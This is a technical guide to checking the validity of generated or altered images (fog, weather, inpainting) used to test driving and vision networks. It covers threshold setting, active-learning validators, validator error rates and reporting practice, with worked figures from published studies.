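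Matched pairs take the most work per image, but a few are worth testing before the main test begins, because the rest of the work is pointless if the generator fails this check. The check can be small. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* used 53 scenes drawn at random from both passed and failed tests, and three annotators judged whether each re-created scene matched the rendering. A driving team can't control when fog comes, but it can return to the same stretch of road when it does.

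### Thresholds from human tolerance

One way to set a threshold is to find out how much alteration people can tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measure alteration with visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered image. Their measure of visual change is

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

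They set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. They then find the limit in four steps:

1. Alter images at random strengths, so that the visual change covers the whole range from 0 to 1.
2. Show each image for 0.2 seconds and ask whether it contains a car. Five people judge each image.
3. Group the images by visual change and compute people's accuracy in each group.
4. Set the limit where accuracy first falls significantly below accuracy on the original images.

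About 2,000 people took part, and the study covered eight alterations of ImageNet photographs and four of the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. The limits for the four alterations that appear in both sets were:

| Alteration | Limit for ImageNet | Limit for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The limits differ between the two sets and between alterations. On ImageNet, the limit was 0.98 for blur and 0.48 for random color changes, so no single limit would suit both. Hu and colleagues warn against reusing a limit on images from a different distribution.

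The limit also depends on the question. Hu and colleagues computed a second limit, at which people's answers begin to differ from their answers on the original images, so it needs no correct labels. For contrast changes on ImageNet, this limit was 0.28, compared with 0.77 for the first.

A driving team could use the same procedure with a different task, such as choosing a steering direction. In the fourth step, instead of using a significance test, it should decide in advance what drop in accuracy is acceptable, such as 5 percentage points, and find the visual change at which that drop occurs. A significance test makes the limit depend on the number of participants. With more answers, a smaller drop becomes significant, so the limit falls even though people's eyesight has not changed.

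VIF suits blur, noise and changes in brightness or contrast, and perhaps a simple fog filter, but not a generator that moves a tree or redraws a house. The team needs labeled examples for images from that kind of generator.

The human testing takes moderate effort. Hu and colleagues collected about 10,000 answers per alteration, half of them on original images. At 2 seconds per answer, this would take five or six hours in total. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that some kinds of alteration affect people similarly, so one experiment might cover several of them.

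### Thresholds from labeled examples

A more general method is to have people label a random sample of the generator's unfiltered output and count the errors at several thresholds. Suppose 160 of 200 frames are valid and 40 are invalid, and a higher score means a better match with the source image:

| Threshold | Frames accepted | Invalid frames among them | Valid frames rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
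| 0.80 | 170 | 17 (10%) | 7 of 160 (4%) |
| 0.90 | 136 | 6 (4%) | 30 of 160 (19%) |
| 0.95 | 91 | 1 (1%) | 70 of 160 (44%) |

A team that plans to investigate every failure by hand might choose a threshold of 0.80, since people will catch the invalid frames later. The threshold needs to be stricter if the team wants to publish a failure rate without further checks.

If the valid frames a team rejects are mostly dense fog, the remaining frames make the test too easy, even if the generator can easily make more. The team should therefore compare fog density, brightness and location between the valid frames it accepts and those it rejects.

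The team should measure the final error rate on a second sample, because the threshold that looks best on the first sample partly reflects luck. If a sample of *n* accepted frames contains no invalid ones, the true share of invalid frames is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the share is below 5 percent thus takes at least 60 accepted frames, and below 1 percent at least 300.

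### Active learning over several scores

In their January 2025 study, Ghobari and colleagues replace the single threshold with a classifier that combines 13 scores, including PSNR, SSIM, VIF, a segmentation score and reconstruction error. Active learning means that the program asks people only about the cases it finds difficult:

1. People label a random part of the images as valid or invalid.
2. The classifier learns to predict these labels from the 13 scores.
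3. It labels every remaining image for which its confidence is high enough, for example at least 0.95.
4. People label a small batch of the images that are left.
5. The classifier trains again with the new labels, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until every image has a label.

Ghobari and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One contained 6,493 power-line images to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow, and 54 percent of them were valid. The other contained 1,574 of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures from Hu and colleagues, of which 81 percent were valid. All the images already had human labels, so whenever the program would have asked a person, it used the existing label instead.

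The published accuracy covers the whole dataset, including human-labeled images, which count as correct. The last column below shows the classifier's error rate on the remaining images.

| Dataset | Labeled by people | Accuracy on the whole dataset | Classifier's error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 19.5% (about 1,270 images) | 96% | 5.0% |
| Power lines | 43.0% (about 2,790) | 99% | 1.8% |
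| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% (about 770) | 96% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% (about 1,290) | 99% | 5.6% |

The method saves a lot of labeling work on the power-line images. If people labeled 19.5 percent of them and a program accepted all the others, accuracy would be only 63 percent. The method saves less on CIFAR-10, where labeling 48.8 percent of the images and accepting the rest would give 90 percent accuracy. These results are the best of 720 settings tried on each dataset, so a team with new images will probably have to label somewhat more.

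With equal numbers of labels, combining the scores improved accuracy by an average of 4.6 percent over VIF alone and 15 percent over reconstruction error alone. Active learning added another 7.5 percent. Part of this last gain may come from easier test images, because Ghobari and colleagues tested each method on the images it had not used for training, and active learning had already moved many of the difficult ones into the training set.

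Reconstruction error had a correlation of only 0.02 with validity on the power-line images, compared with 0.70 for VIF and 0.78 for the similarity of the two images' features. Ghobari and colleagues suspect that their autoencoder did not suit these images. The unfamiliar weather may also have raised the error for good and bad images alike. A team that screened its weather images by reconstruction error alone would have done little better than chance.

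### How often a semantic validator is wrong

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* describes a semantic validator for steering tests and measures its errors against human judgment. The validator segments the road in the source and altered images, compares the two areas using the one-class segmentation score (OC-TSS), and accepts the altered image if the score is at least 0.9 out of 1.

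To choose this threshold, the researchers took 150 simulator images, sorted them by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and compared scores within and between the groups. They then looked at samples of accepted and rejected images and picked a strict value. The method can show that a threshold separates a left turn from a straight road. But all 150 images came directly from the simulator, so none contained a generator's typical mistakes, such as a widened road or an extra junction.

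For the human check, the researchers took 18 accepted and 18 rejected images from each of three generators, 108 in all. People saw each image beside its source and judged whether the road had the same shape and direction. At least two thirds of them agreed on 87 of the 108 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejects | 16 | 20 |

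The study reports that the validator wrongly accepts 3 percent of images, which is 3 of all 87 judged pairs, including those the validator rejected. A tester who uses only accepted images needs to know the share of accepted images that are invalid, which is 3 of 51, or 5.9 percent. With so few images, the true share could be from about 2 to 16 percent.

Half of the 108 images were accepted, so 3 of the 21 pairs without a consensus must have been accepted and 18 rejected. Counting these pairs as invalid, because they have no clear label, raises the invalid share of accepted images to 6 of 54, or 11 percent.

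It is also useful to know how many of the invalid images get through. In the sample, 3 of 23 did, or 13 percent. This figure does not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected images, while a real generator may produce far more of one than the other. If the validator accepts a share *a* of a generator's images, and the error rates within the accepted and rejected groups stay the same, the share of invalid images that pass is

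$$\frac{0.059\,a}{0.059\,a + 0.556\,(1-a)}$$

Of the 36 rejected images, 20 were invalid, a share of 0.556. If the validator accepts 80 percent of the images, about 30 percent of the invalid images pass, since 0.047/(0.047 + 0.111) ≈ 0.30.

The three generators in the study had very different acceptance rates:

| Generator | Images accepted | Invalid images that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 52% | 10% |
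| Inpainting with refinement | 88% | 44% |
| Inpainting | over 99% | over 90% |

The last column is only an illustration, because it applies the same two error rates to every generator. Inpainting leaves the road pixels untouched, so it may produce few invalid images, and nearly all of its accepted images are probably valid. The study pools all three generators in one table, but a team should make a separate table for each.

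Rejected images also take time to replace. Instruction editing was faster per image than inpainting (0.9 seconds versus 1.2), but a test drive took longer with it (77 minutes versus 53) because the program had to regenerate so many rejected images. Repeated attempts also increase the chance of accepting a bad image. Suppose a generator bends the road every time it alters a certain frame, and the validator misses 10 percent of such errors. After five attempts, there is a 41 percent chance that one of the bad images has passed. It is safer to limit the number of attempts and record the frames for which none succeeded.

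The validator checks only the shape of the classes it compares. In a later trial with city streets in CARLA, an image had to score at least 0.9 on each of five classes: road, vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights. A driving system that had run no red lights in the unaltered simulator ran 25 in altered scenes. Some of these may be real faults, but the score compares which pixels belong to a traffic light and ignores the color of the lamp, so an image in which the generator had turned a red light green could pass. Someone should check the lights in those frames before reporting the 25 violations.

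### From invalid images to false failures

At an error rate of 5.9 percent, 1,000 accepted images include about 59 invalid ones. If the network fails on 100 of the 1,000 images, the number of failures that come from invalid images depends on how often the network fails on them:

| How often the network fails on invalid images | Failures from invalid images, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| As often as on valid ones | 6 |
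| Five times as often | 24 |
| Every time | 59 |

At worst, more than half of the reported failures are false alarms. At the upper end of the interval, 16 percent, about 160 images would be invalid, enough to account for all 100 failures.

The team can settle the matter by having people label the 100 failed images without seeing the network's answers. This takes far less work than labeling all 1,000. If people find 25 invalid images among the failures, the team should report 75 failures on roughly 941 valid images, a rate of 8 percent instead of 10.

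### What to report

Readers can judge an acceptance rule only if they can see what it rejected and how the team chose it. A report on a test with synthesized images should include:

- the version of the network under test, and the conditions in which it is supposed to work
- the source images and the reference set, with the number of separate drives in each
- every FID or KID, with its feature extractor, number of images, floor and spread
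- every threshold, and the images and labels the team used to set it
- the number of images generated, rejected at each step and regenerated
- a table of the validator's decisions against human labels for each generator, including the images without a consensus
- the exact questions for raters, the number of raters, their agreement and their scores for real images
- the number of failures before and after people checked the failed images
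- the results on matched pairs next to the floor for two real images, or a plain statement that the team had no matched pairs
- the number of failures at a looser and a stricter threshold

The last item shows how much the conclusion depends on the threshold. Arif and colleagues keep severe alterations in their results and give an estimated quality score for each combination, so users can easily try several thresholds.

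### Signs of a badly chosen rule

A threshold taken from earlier papers and not checked on the team's own images is a common warning sign. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh, 2025) accepts an altered street image if its PSNR is at least 20 decibels, a value used in earlier studies. At 20 decibels, the typical pixel error is a tenth of the full brightness range. An image brightened evenly by slightly more than a tenth of the range therefore fails, although anyone could still read the scene, while an image with 1 percent of its pixels turned from black to white passes. In a frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, those changed pixels could form a block of about 145 by 145, large enough to hide a pedestrian.

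The risk grows if a search program optimizes images against the rule. Mzoughi and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to find combinations of noise, missing regions and lost color channels that ruin the segmenter's output while PSNR stays at 20 decibels or more. The segmenter's average overlap with the correct areas fell to 6.4 percent. Such a search favors any image that makes the network fail and passes the rule, even if the rule should have rejected it. An error rate measured on randomly generated images therefore understates the rule's error rate on the images the search finds. People should label a sample of the search's final output.

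A threshold chosen for training can also be wrong for testing. Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built a program that scores generated driving clips from 0 to 1. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and chose 0.2, which kept about half the clips and gave the best results for training perception networks. Adding unfiltered clips to KITTI lowered a detector's average precision from 42.0 to 39.4, while adding filtered clips raised it to 44.5. But the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, so many accepted clips may look poor to people. Such clips are a bigger problem in testing, where each one can produce a false failure, than in training, where good clips can make up for a few bad ones.

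Running the whole rule on real fog photographs and on blank or scrambled frames can reveal other faults, as it does for a single OOD score. Changing the threshold slightly is another useful test. If moving it from 0.90 to 0.89 changes the number of failures by a third, many failures lie close to the threshold, and people should look at those frames first.
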